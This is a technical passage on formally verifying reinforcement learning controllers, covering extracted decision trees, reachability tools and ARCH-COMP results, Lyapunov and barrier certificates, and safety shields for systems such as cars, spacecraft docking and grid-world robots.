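On the standard driving cycle used for training, the table achieved 40.9 miles per gallon and never strayed too far from the required speed. The network it was converted from achieved 46.5 miles per gallon and the existing control logic achieved 38.8, each with eight speed faults, within the ten the test allows. The conversion lost most of the network's fuel saving, but the table still had better fuel economy and fewer speed faults than the existing logic.

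Laflamme and colleagues picked this tree because it did well on that cycle. The performance of other depth-three trees varied a lot, and on new driving cycles they generally used more fuel than larger trees. Trees of depth six generalized to new cycles about as well as the networks did, and performance settled at around depth nine.

Gear 5 in the last row is probably a mistake. It makes the car shift down from eighth gear at high speed when the driver presses the pedal lightly, which neither the network nor the existing logic does. An engineer can see this in the table, change the entry to 8 and test the new policy. The table also shows that the threshold at 3,545 rpm has no effect, because the rows on either side of it are the same in both halves, so 24 entries would be enough. All the evidence for the table comes from simulation, and nobody has proved that it satisfies any safety property.

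### How large a readable tree can be

There is no agreed limit on tree size. Kaptein assumes 32 leaves is the most a person can follow, and Laflamme and colleagues say the acceptable size depends on the use.

It also depends on what the reader wants to do. To trace a single decision, the reader follows one path from the top of the tree to a leaf, which is manageable even in the 769-node Pong tree. Judging the whole policy requires going through all 385 leaves and working out how they interact over time, which hardly anyone could do.

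Lookup tables become too large to review sooner than trees do. A full tree of depth six, the depth that generalized to new driving cycles, has 63 tests and 64 leaves. If the tests all use different thresholds, 21 for each of three variables, the equivalent table has $22^3 = 10{,}648$ entries. A company that needs a table for regulatory reasons may be better off reviewing the tree and generating the table from it.

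A lookup table can often be compressed into a decision tree without changing any action, so a safety proof for the table also holds for the tree. *dtControl 2.0* (2021) presents a tool for this and gives an example in which a table with 232 states became a tree with 33 nodes.

The tree can be smaller still if it is allowed to perform slightly worse than the best policy. *dtControl2+ε* (2026) describes a successor that guarantees a loss of at most ε, a user-set limit. On 38 standard problems, its trees were at most half the size of those from the strongest competing tool in 23 cases, and about a tenth of the size or less in 10. With ε = 0.01, nearly half the problems needed only a single node, which means that always taking the same action was almost optimal, something nobody had noticed before.

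This guarantee is more useful than a percentage of matching actions because it limits how much worse the simplified policy can do over a whole run. The allowed loss must still be small enough for the requirement. If the probability of a crash must be at most 0.001, an allowed loss of 0.01 is ten times the limit.

Even for a small tree, reading it and checking it with a solver can reveal different mistakes. The toy Pong tree had only 31 nodes, but it took a solver to find the starting state from which the paddle misses. An engineer could spot the odd downshift in the gearbox at a glance, but a solver would have found it only if someone had thought to write a requirement against it. Kaptein warns that a readable tree can create a false sense of security because it may still behave unexpectedly in untested states.

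## Verifying a continuous policy without a finite state model

A decision tree is easier to check than the network it imitates, but it is a different policy, so a proof about the tree may not hold for the network. The remaining option is to verify the network itself together with the equations of motion. One way is reachability analysis, which tracks all the states the system can reach within a limited time. The other is to find a certificate, a function of the state that reduces a claim about whole runs to a condition on single steps.

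### Following a set through the loop

Reachability analysis begins with a set of starting states, usually a box, and repeats two steps:

1. Bound the actions the network can output anywhere in the set.
2. Compute a new set that contains every state the system can enter under those actions.

If none of the reachable sets overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe for the number of steps they cover. The method is sound because each set over-approximates the states the system can reach, but the error in each set carries over to the next.

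Most of the excess comes from ignoring the link between state and action, as a system with one variable shows. The state $x$ lies between −1 and 1, the policy outputs $u = x$, and the next state is $x' = x - 0.5u$. Substituting gives $x' = 0.5x$, so the true range of $x'$ is [−0.5, 0.5]. A tool that bounds the policy's output first and the next state second keeps only the range of $u$, which is [−1, 1]. It has to allow for $x = 1$ with $u = -1$, a pair this policy never produces, so it computes a range of [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps the computed range is about ±58 and the stable controller looks unstable, although every real state is within 0.001 of zero.

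*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) calls this the dependency problem. The remedy is to pass on bounds written in terms of $x$. Even if the tool has only the bounds $x - 0.1 \le u \le x + 0.1$, it can derive $0.5x - 0.05 \le x' \le 0.5x + 0.05$, which gives [−0.55, 0.55].

For a real network, the tool obtains such bounds by replacing each neuron with straight lines. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading network verifier does this. If the input $z$ of a ReLU neuron lies between $l < 0$ and $r > 0$, then

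$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{r\,(z-l)}{r-l}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The verifier works backwards from the output, choosing the upper or lower line for each neuron according to the sign of its weight, until only the state is left.

The policy $u = x$ is also a network with two neurons, $u = \max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$. An upper bound on $x'$ needs the lower line of the first neuron and the upper line of the second:

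$$x' \le x - 0.5\,\alpha x + 0.5\,(0.5 - 0.5x) = (0.75 - 0.5\alpha)\,x + 0.25.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the upper bound is 1, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is 0.5, which is the exact maximum. The verifier therefore searches for slopes that give tight bounds.

Zonotopes solve the same problem by describing the state and the action in terms of shared unknowns. Here $x = e$ and $u = e$ for some $e$ between −1 and 1, so the subtraction leaves $0.5e$.

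### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. Its 2026 report on neural network controllers, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, compares four tools on 12 problems with up to 12 state variables. The networks have at most five hidden layers and about a thousand neurons. The table gives computing times in seconds for three of the tools on some of the problems.

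| Problem | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 1 s | undecided | 67 | 825 |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 412 | 135 | not verified |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | undecided |
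| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | undecided | no result | undecided |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a problem is to verify. CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor in half a minute, but no tool solved the docking problem, which has four variables. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the docking problem's safety requirement, a speed limit that is a nonlinear condition on the position and velocity variables. CORA's reachable set grew uncontrollably on this problem, even though simulated runs looked stable.

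Frequent decisions also make verification harder, because each one can add to the error. A cartpole controller that acts every 0.02 seconds makes 500 decisions in ten seconds. CORA verified this problem in 227 seconds, but only after the starting range was shrunk to 40% in each of four variables, leaving less than 3% of the original volume.

The quadrotor result is narrower than "12 variables" suggests, because six of them start at exactly zero. JuliaReach could prove the same property only after shrinking the range of the other six a hundredfold. Still, this is considerable progress. In the LinCon comparison of 2023, two other network verifiers completed only two steps of a 12-variable quadrotor in two hours, whereas CORA now covers 50 decisions. (The controllers and starting sets may differ.)

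Training a controller on sets of states instead of single points can make it much easier to verify. CORA verified the second navigation controller, which was trained this way, about 180 times faster than the first. Sasaki and colleagues describe only the docking and navigation controllers as products of reinforcement learning. Most of the others imitate an existing controller, so the competition provides less evidence about reinforcement learning than its subject suggests.

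Disproving safety is often easier than proving it, because one unsafe run is enough. Three tools showed within seven seconds that a 12-variable airplane controller violates its requirement. They found a starting state that leads to a violation, then computed rigorous bounds around the single run from that state.

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. The other three tools proved that the pendulum controller meets its requirement when it acts every 0.05 seconds. When it reacts continuously, the pendulum misses its target from one corner of the starting set. Both results are correct, but only the first applies to a computer that acts every 0.05 seconds.

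The 2026 competition reused the 2025 problems, and the set of solved problems hardly changed. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Searching from both ends

Bak and Tran could search backwards from a collision because they had rounded the network's inputs. Without rounding, finding all the inputs that lead to a given output is much harder, so most tools only search forwards.

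*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward search. When disturbances affect the system, a state can have several possible successors, so "the states that lead to this set" has two meanings. To verify safety, the backward search needs every state from which the system *may* enter the unsafe set, and it can safely include extra ones. To verify that the system reaches a goal, it needs states from which the system *must* arrive, and it can safely omit some.

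If a forward search shows that all runs are inside some region after five steps, and a backward search shows that every state in that region reaches the goal five steps later, then the system reaches the goal in ten steps. Each search accumulates only five steps of error. In tests on representative benchmarks, the new backward algorithms clearly outperformed earlier ones, and adding them to a forward search improved its results. The method applies to ReLU networks and discrete-time systems.

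### Conditions that hold at every step

A reachability proof covers a limited time unless the sets stop growing. Certificates avoid this limit. Let $g(x)$ be the state one step after $x$ under the policy, with the target at $x = 0$. A Lyapunov function $V$ satisfies

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \text{ for } x \ne 0, \qquad V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x)$$

for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. One can think of $V$ as energy that the system loses at every step. In the one-variable example, $g(x) = 0.5x$. With $V(x) = x^2$, each step leaves a quarter of the previous value, so the condition holds with $\kappa = 0.75$, and the state converges to zero. The proof never computes a reachable set.

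In practice the verifier checks the decrease only inside a box $\mathcal{B}$, and a run might leave the box while $V$ is still falling. After that the proof says nothing about it. Li and colleagues therefore certify only the part of the box where $V$ is below some level $\rho$. For every $x$ in $\mathcal{B}$, the verifier has to show that

$$V(x) \ge \rho \quad\text{or}\quad \big(V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) \text{ and } g(x) \in \mathcal{B}\big).$$

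A run that starts below $\rho$ then stays in the box and below $\rho$, so the condition applies again at the next step.

A barrier function proves safety instead of convergence. It is a function $h$ that is at least zero on a set of safe states and negative outside it. In continuous time, with $\dot x = f(x,\pi(x))$, the condition is

$$\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x,\pi(x)) \ge -\lambda\,h(x) \quad\text{wherever } h(x) \ge 0,$$

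for some positive $\lambda$. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The closer the system comes to the border, the more slowly $h$ may fall, and at the border it may not fall at all.

For the car that drives towards a wall, a natural choice for $h$ is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. Time moves in steps in this example, so the condition is that $h$ must not become negative. At 6 metres per second and 8 metres from the wall, $h$ is 2. Braking keeps it at 2, whereas holding the speed for another second reduces it to −4. Checking $h$ one step ahead therefore identifies holding the speed as a fatal decision while the car is still 8 metres away.

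An engineer can write $h$ by hand for this car. On harder systems, a second neural network usually learns the certificate, and the verifier must then analyse both networks and the dynamics together. Marzari and colleagues point out that this shifts the burden of verification without removing it.

### Training against counterexamples

A certificate that meets its conditions at a million sampled states may still violate them at states in between. The usual procedure therefore alternates between training and verification. Training adjusts the certificate, and usually the policy too, until no sampled state violates the conditions. A verifier then searches the whole region for a violation. If it finds one, that state or nearby ones are added to the training data and training resumes. The procedure ends when the verifier proves that there are no violations. The proof applies to the final policy,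 which may differ considerably from the one reinforcement learning produced.

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, applied this to spacecraft docking, with the network verifier Marabou. The spacecraft has to reach the dock without ever exceeding its speed limit. Their certificate combines both kinds of condition, for two thresholds $p < q$:

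- $V$ is at most $p$ at every starting state.
- $V$ is at least $q$ at every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the goal with $V \le p$, one step lowers $V$ by at least $\epsilon$.

If $V$ starts at or below $p$, it can never climb to $q$, and it can't fall forever because it has a lower bound, so the run must reach the goal. But with the study's values of $p = 1$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-7}$, a run whose $V$ could fall as far as −10 could take up to 110 million steps to get there. In simulation, runs with networks of similar size took 50 to 60 steps.

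Simulations also showed that safety can vary widely between networks. In 4,000 runs each, a network with two layers of 64 neurons always respected the speed limit, while one with two layers of 32 did so in only 5% of runs, although it always docked.

The plain certificate succeeded in one of 25 attempts, each limited to 12 hours. Mandal and colleagues then fixed the values of $V$ inside the goal and unsafe regions in advance, which guarantees the second condition. This worked for starting positions up to 3 metres from the dock in each direction, but not up to 4 metres.

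To cover more distant starts, they built the controller in stages. The first policy brings the spacecraft to the dock from nearby, the second brings it from further out to where the first is already safe, and so on. The five stages covered starts up to 11 metres away in each direction and took a little over 5.7 hours. The finished controller has five small policies and a rule for switching between them. In the unsolved ARCH-COMP version, the spacecraft starts 70 to 106 metres away along each axis, and the controller is a single, much larger network.

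Training can also use the verifier. Linear bounds depend smoothly enough on the network's weights for gradient methods, so training can raise the guaranteed lower bound directly instead of repairing individual failures. Li and colleagues report that a controller for a two-dimensional quadrotor trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained only on counterexamples.

### Building part of the proof into the certificate

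Some networks satisfy part of the Lyapunov condition whatever their weights. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use

$$V(x) = \tfrac12\,\lVert G(x) - G(0)\rVert^2,$$

where $G$ is a network that never brings two states closer together than a fixed fraction of their distance. This makes $V$ positive everywhere except at the target, so the verifier only has to check that $V$ decreases.

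On an inverted pendulum with two state variables, this function certified an average area of 132, compared with 60 for a simple quadratic function and 40 for an ordinary network. Training, verification and enlarging the certified region took 259 seconds. The same steps took 156 seconds on a path-following vehicle, also with two variables. There, the quadratic function certified more than twice as large an area after the enlargement, so a designer should try the quadratic first.

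The verifier skips a small neighbourhood of the target, where the decrease becomes too small to check reliably. Ledesma Martin and Pauli note that verification with this exclusion can guarantee practical stability but not exact convergence. Li and colleagues leave out a similar neighbourhood in continuous time.

A third kind of certificate, a contraction metric, shows that different runs of the system approach each other. It defines a distance $d$ between states such that

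$$d(x(t), y(t)) \le e^{-ct}\,d(x(0), y(0))$$

for any two runs $x$ and $y$, as long as they and the shortest path between them stay in the certified region. If one of the runs is a planned flight path, the other converges to it.

Harapanahalli and colleagues trained a controller and a metric for a quadrotor with ten state variables in 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The region spans 20 metres in each direction, speeds up to 5 metres per second along each axis, and tilts up to 22.5 degrees. They set $c = 0.1$, so the guaranteed distance halves about every seven seconds.

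Part of their success comes from avoiding the dependency problem by writing the contraction condition in a form that repeats fewer terms. In a small example, the standard formula gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, while theirs gives −5 to 0. Contraction requires that the value never be positive, so only the second range proves it.

However, this doesn't show that the quadrotor stays in the region. Some simulated runs left it and came back. For a safety case, the designer would still need a barrier function or a reachability proof.

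### Cells return as branch and bound

Direct methods also divide the state space when their bounds are too loose. They split inconclusive boxes, a procedure called branch and bound that verifiers of single decisions also use.

For the one-variable system, the crude method that treats $u$ as independent overshoots the true limit of 0.5 by half the width of a piece, so it needs 100 pieces to get within 0.01. Dividing each of six variables the same way would produce $100^6$ pieces, or a trillion. Linear bounds make most of this splitting unnecessary, and with them the one-variable system needs none.

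In the competition, larger problems still had to be split into many pieces. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting set into $8 \times 8 \times 8 \times 2 = 1{,}024$ pieces and the ordinary navigation controller's into 640, though 25 were enough for the robustly trained navigation controller. Ledesma Martin and Pauli solve a separate optimisation problem in each cell of a partition, even with two state variables. Harapanahalli and colleagues divide the two tilt angles into 100 combinations. They also check $2^n$ extreme matrices for $n$ state variables, which is 1,024 for ten variables and over a billion for 30.

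The verifier can slow this growth by splitting only the boxes that are still undecided, and by splitting them along the variable that affects the bound most. If the lower bound is $a_1x_1 + \dots + a_nx_n + b$, alpha-beta-CROWN usually splits the variable $x_i$ for which $|a_i|$ times the box's width along $x_i$ is largest. A graphics processor can also handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. Even so, the number of boxes that direct methods must check still grows exponentially in the worst case.

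Unlike the cells used to train a policy, the boxes exist only in the proof, so the designer can refine them as often as necessary without changing or retraining the policy.

### When the proof fails

A failed proof can mean that the policy is unsafe, that the bounds are too loose, or that time ran out. The designer should look for a real failure first. Alpha-beta-CROWN uses gradients to search for a violating state before it computes any bounds, and CORA begins with random simulations. If the search finds no violation, tighter bounds, more splitting or a smaller starting set may allow the proof to succeed, though with a smaller starting set the proof covers fewer initial states.

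If the failure is real, the policy has to change. Retraining may introduce new failures elsewhere, and Kresse and colleagues add that fine-tuning methods generally aren't guaranteed to finish.

The paper's own method, ReachECO, backtracks from each failure and overrides the action only in selected cells. If it proves that no allowed action can prevent a failure once the system is in a region, it records that region and avoids it in later searches.

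This local repair is possible because each cell has one action that the tool can replace. In the digital circuits that Kresse and colleagues repair, the patch leaves the action in every other cell unchanged. An ordinary network has no cells to patch, and changing one weight can alter its actions across much of the state space, so the designer has to verify the whole network again after each round of retraining.

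## Adding a discrete safety filter to a deep policy

If every round of retraining requires a new proof, a designer may prefer a proof that doesn't involve the network. A shield is a table that lists the safe actions for each cell of a finite model. The network still receives the exact state and chooses an action, but the shield blocks any action that isn't on the list. The network itself stays unverified, but the proof covers every policy that acts through the shield, so the network can be any size and the designer can retrain it without redoing the proof.

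### Deleting cells until the rest are safe

To build a shield, a program starts with all the cells that lie wholly inside the safe set. It deletes every cell in which each action could lead out of the current set, and repeats this until nothing changes. If $\Delta(c,a)$ is the set of cells the system could enter from cell $c$ under action $a$, one round is

$$K_{i+1} = \{\,c \in K_i : \Delta(c,a) \subseteq K_i \text{ for some action } a\,\}.$$

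Once the set has settled at some $K$, the shield allows an action $a$ in a cell $c$ if $\Delta(c,a) \subseteq K$.

Suppose cells 0 to 4 describe a robot's distance from a ledge, and cell 0 is over the edge. "Approach" moves the robot one or two cells toward the ledge. "Retreat" leaves it in place or moves it one cell away from the ledge, except in cell 1, where the ground is loose and the robot either stays or falls to cell 0.

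| Cell | Approach leads to | Retreat leads to | Allowed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 or 2 | 4 | both |
| 3 | 2 or 1 | 3 or 4 | retreat |
| 2 | 1 or 0 | 2 or 3 | retreat |
| 1 | 0 | 1 or 0 | none |

The program deletes cell 1 in the first round because both actions there could end in cell 0. Approaching from cell 3 leads to cell 2 or 1. Neither is over the edge, but cell 1 is no longer in the set, so the shield forbids approaching from cell 3. The second round deletes nothing because retreating keeps the robot within cells 2 to 4. The shield therefore allows approaching only from cell 4.

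A rule that checked only one step ahead would allow approach in cell 3. The robot could then end up in cell 1 with no safe action left, much like the car that followed its braking rule and still hit the wall.

The procedure always ends, because each round except the last deletes at least one cell. Every remaining cell has an allowed action, and allowed actions lead only to remaining cells, so a robot that starts in a remaining cell never reaches cell 0. The remaining cells play the same role as the region where a barrier function is at least zero. The proof also holds for a continuous system if $\Delta$ includes every real successor, as it does in any sound grid.

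In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) also proved that such a shield forbids no more than it has to. Each forbidden action could lead to failure in some environment that fits the finite model, whatever the policy did afterwards. A less restrictive shield therefore needs a more precise model.

### Before or after the network's choice

A pre-shield removes the forbidden actions before the policy chooses, while a post-shield replaces the chosen action if it is forbidden. The replacement can be a fixed action, such as braking, or the allowed action that the network rates highest.

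In a random environment, a shield that rules out every possible failure may leave no actions at all. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compute a risk for each action:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s').$$

Here $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of failure that any policy could achieve from $s'$. The shield allows actions whose risk is at most a chosen threshold, or the least risky ones if none qualifies.

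This threshold limits the risk of each decision, but the risk can add up over a run. Suppose driving fast causes a crash with probability 0.05 and otherwise returns the robot to the same state, while driving slowly is always safe. The formula gives driving fast a risk of 0.05 because it assumes the safest possible behaviour afterwards. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield allows driving fast every time, and a robot that always drives fast crashes within 20 steps with probability $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by applying the threshold to the whole policy.

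### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four domains. In one, a controller must keep a 100-litre tank from overflowing or running dry by opening and closing an inlet valve. The valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second when open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out of the tank. After each switch, the valve must stay open or closed for three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before the controller can close it again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. The shielded learners found the best policy considerably sooner than the unshielded ones.

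Two of the domains used deep networks. In the first, a car had to drive around a block without hitting the walls. The network received the car's position and heading, but the shield only needed information about which walls were less than 60 pixels away. This margin looks ample, because the car, which moves 3 pixels and can turn 7.5 degrees per step, needs about 23 pixels to turn away from a wall it is facing. The shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

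The other deep network played the submarine game Seaquest from screen images. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing without rescued divers while it still had enough oxygen. The submarine never broke either rule, and its score was about the same as without the shield. The shield read the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator. A real vehicle would have to measure such quantities, so the guarantee would depend on its sensors.

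### Training with the shield or adding it later

A post-shield can make a trained network safe, but the network may perform badly under it. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) measured this on systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes. In the cruise control task, a car has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing, and a lower cost is better.

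| Use of the shield | Cost |
|---|---|
| During training and afterwards | 6,912 |
| Only after training, random choice among allowed actions | 11,371 |
| Only after training, replacements chosen to reduce cost | 10,768 |

A policy trained without the shield may rely on actions that the shield later forbids, and choosing better replacements for those actions recovers little of the lost performance. It is therefore better to include the shield in training when possible. Penalizing failures cannot replace the shield, because it made the unshielded policies safer but did not guarantee their safety. The tested policies came from Uppaal Stratego, which learns on adaptive cells, so the size of the performance loss may differ for deep networks.

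The Aalborg shields are not strictly sound, because the program finds each cell's successors by simulating evenly spaced points in the cell and can miss some. For the bouncing ball task, this took 19 minutes, while a sound computation on the same grid took 41 hours. Brorholt and colleagues tested the shields with an agent that acts at random, which challenges a shield more than a trained policy does. On one of the grids, a shield based on two points per dimension let the ball stop bouncing. With four points, they saw no failures in a million runs, which puts the failure probability below about five in a million at 99% confidence. This is strong statistical evidence, but only for the random agent, and another policy might take the missed transitions more often.

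### Safe but stuck

A shield doesn't ensure that the system achieves anything. The robot near the ledge could retreat forever.

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in a small grid world and then blocked its usual route with new obstacles. With an ordinary shield that replaced every unsafe action with "stop", the agent stood in front of the obstacles indefinitely. Their predictive shield checks the policy several steps ahead. If it finds danger, it simulates further learning in the nearby cells, with the shield active, and uses the updated values to choose an action.

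Without lookahead, the agent went round in a loop. With one step of lookahead, it reached the goal on paths about 6% longer than the shortest possible. A second step reduced the excess to 5% but raised the computing time from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds per move. In another test, where a closed gate opened at the third step, the ordinary shield did best, but only because waiting happened to be the right choice.

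The agent used a table of values rather than a deep network, and the method assumes that a safe fallback controller is already available. Moving obstacles would be much harder to handle. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps. That is more than half of a 7 × 7 grid, so a shield that forbade all of them would leave the agent little room to move.

### Keeping the grid small

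A shield's grid grows with each added variable. Using coarser cells can't always offset this, because the deletions can spread until no cell is left. This happened in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) with a cartpole grid of 20 × 20 cells, but a 30 × 30 grid gave a usable shield.

Both grids cover only the pole's angle and angular velocity. The pole must stay near upright, and under the equations of motion the cart's position and speed don't affect whether it does. Including them at the same granularity would have taken $30^4 = 810{,}000$ cells instead of 900. The best answer to the objection about dimension is that the shield needs only the inputs that affect safety, even though a network may use hundreds.

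The designer has to identify correctly which variables affect safety. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Uppaal Coshy* that leaving out a variable can make the shield unsound. Their tool fixes each omitted variable at its initial value, which is harmless for a variable that only records costs but dangerous for one such as the slipperiness of a road.

Better coordinates can also reduce the number of cells. The bouncing ball's height and speed change constantly, but its energy stays the same while it is in the air. Replacing height with energy cut the grid from 520,000 cells to 650 and the computing time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds.

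Uppaal Coshy can also compress a finished shield by merging neighbouring cells that allow the same actions. It reduced a shield for the ball from 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions without changing what the shield allows. The smaller shield fits more easily on an embedded computer, but the program still has to compute the full grid first.

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) replace one large shield with several small ones for systems with several controllers. They tested this on a line of cars. Their computation of a joint shield for three cars was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. With a narrower range of distances, the joint shield took 78 minutes to compute, while separate shields took 3 seconds. For ten cars, they computed one local shield in 6.5 seconds and used it in all nine controlled cars.

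Separate shields need assumptions about each other. A car in the middle of a line has no safe strategy on its own, because it can't stop the car behind from hitting it. Its shield therefore assumes that the car behind keeps its distance, which that car's shield guarantees. Designers have to find such assumptions by hand. In this example, each assumption depends on the car behind, but *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also allows circular arrangements, in which all the controllers rely on one another.

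The same experiments give some idea of how blocking actions affects a policy's cost. The best unshielded deep policy for the ten cars had a cost of 16,854, against 26,435 for the shielded policies. It achieved this by driving very close to the car in front and risking a crash, so at least part of the difference comes from avoiding that risk. Other unshielded policies did far worse, often with costs above 100,000, mainly because of crash penalties. In a simulated chemical plant with ten production units, the shielded policies had a lower cost than the best unshielded one, at 172 against 291. The shielded policies again came from Stratego, so the learning method may explain part of both results.

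### Verifying a plan before learning

A finite model can also restrict a learner to a plan that a model checker has verified. *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies* (Mason, Calinescu and colleagues, 2017) applied this to a robot that collects flags in a building with security cameras. The robot must reach the exit with probability at least 0.75 and collect more than two flags on average.

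The abstract model treats each room as a single location, which reduces the number of states from 14,976 to 448. Mason and colleagues generated 10,000 random plans for moving between rooms, and a model checker found that 14 met both requirements. They picked three plans with different balances between safety and reward. The learner then had to follow a chosen plan from room to room while discovering where the flags were and where to cross each doorway.

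| Training | Probability of reaching the exit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Without a plan | 0.72 | 4.01 |
| Plan A | 0.90 | 2.85 |
| Plan B | 0.81 | 3.62 |
| Plan C | 0.78 | 4.50 |

Plan C was better on both measures than training without a plan, and needed 100,000 training runs instead of 20 million. But restrictions slowed learning in a second task, in which a system prompts a person with dementia through washing their hands. The plans often ruled out a prompt, so the system had fewer chances to learn which voice worked best and needed 100 million runs instead of one million.

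The guarantee is weaker than a shield's because the abstract model under-approximates the danger, while a sound shield has to over-approximate it. For each doorway, the model uses the detection probability at the spot where the camera's view is poorest, but detection is three times as likely in full view. The verified figures therefore hold only once the robot has learned to cross at the best spots, an assumption that Mason and colleagues state explicitly. During training, the robot may be caught much more often.

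### Where the model comes from

Pranger and Könighofer report that few reinforcement learning projects use shields, partly because shields require a formal model and partly because the tools have been hard to connect to ordinary training software. Their Python library, TempestPy, removes most of the second obstacle. It also generates models automatically for a family of grid worlds. For other environments, the user has to write the model and a function that maps each observation to a state in the model. A mistake in that function can make the shield look up the wrong state and allow a dangerous action, even if the shield's table is correct.

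Hamel-De le Court and colleagues address the case where the transition probabilities are unknown. They estimate a range for each of these probabilities from samples and build the shield for the worst case within those ranges. The safety guarantee therefore holds with high confidence rather than certainty. With few samples, the ranges are wide and the shield has to be conservative, but in their experiments the shielded policies earned more reward as the number of samples grew.

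## Choosing a method as control problems grow

A shield can leave out variables that don't affect safety, but a policy learned on cells usually needs all of them, so its grid grows very quickly. If each of $n$ variables has $k$ intervals, every interval of one variable can occur with every interval of the others, which gives $k^n$ cells. The cartpole check that stopped at 10 million cells ran at about 670 cells per second. At that speed, a grid with 100 intervals per variable would take this long:

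| State variables | Cells | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^4$ | 15 seconds |
| 4 | $10^8$ | 41 hours |
| 6 | $10^{12}$ | 47 years |

Checking cells in parallel on 128 processors would cut the 47 years to about four and a half months if the work were divided perfectly. But each extra variable multiplies the work by 100, so 128 processors make up for only about one more.

These times assume that the check visits every cell, but it rarely has to. The mountain car search in *Learning on Abstract Domains* visited only about one cell in 19,000, although a wider range of starting states would reach more. Cells can also vary in size, with small ones covering only the regions that need them.

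In other respects the estimate is too low. A box that crosses one cell border in each dimension touches $2^n$ cells, which is 16 for four variables and 64 for six. A six-variable check therefore has more transitions to follow from each cell than the four-variable cartpole check.

### What each method needs and what it proves

The dimensions in this table come from tests with very different starting sets and time limits. They show what researchers have managed so far, not where a method stops working.

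| Method | Knowledge of the dynamics | Object of the proof | Guarantee | Largest test | Main cost | Effect on performance | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table learned on a grid | bounds on each cell's successors | the table | unlimited time | 2 variables | number of cells | coarse control | if small |
| Search of a finite environment | exact transition probabilities | the policy as it runs | exact failure probability | 1.8 million states | reachable states | none | depends on the policy |
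| Network trained on cells | equations of motion | the network with its cells | limited or unlimited time | 6 variables, or 12 with a single cell | reachable cells | often small, sometimes a large loss | no |
| Trained network with rounded inputs | equations of motion | the rounded network | unlimited time, but only at the moments of decision | 5 variables | cells that could lead to failure | unmeasured | no |
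| Finite model around a network | equations, and probabilities of faults | the original network | unlimited time, or a bound on the risk over a few steps | 4 variables | cells, and bounding the network in each | none | no |
| Extracted tree or program | equations of motion | the tree or program | limited or unlimited time | 6 variables for trees, 18 for linear rules | sets that straddle a threshold | slight to large loss | if small |
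| Reachability analysis | equations of motion | the original network | limited time | 12 variables | error added at each decision | none | no |
| Certificate | equations of motion | usually a retrained network | unlimited time | 4 variables for safety, 10 for convergence | splitting and retraining | depends on the retraining | no |
| Shield | a sound model of the variables that affect safety | any policy behind the shield | unlimited time | few variables in the shield, any number in the policy | cells in the shield | a loss if added after training | the shield, if small |

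### Two surveys on scaling

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey from February 2026, argues strongly against finite models. It calls the assumption that they can represent a robot's environment faithfully "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases", and adds that they tend to explode in size. In its ranking, finite models scale worst but support the richest requirements, such as "visit both offices again and again, and never enter the conference room while it is busy". Certificates scale best but are mostly limited to showing that a system stays within a region or settles down. Reachability analysis comes in between.

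A safety proof does not need a perfectly faithful model, because an over-approximation is sound even if it includes impossible transitions. But the designer still needs reliable bounds on the motion, which may not be available for a robot in a cluttered building.

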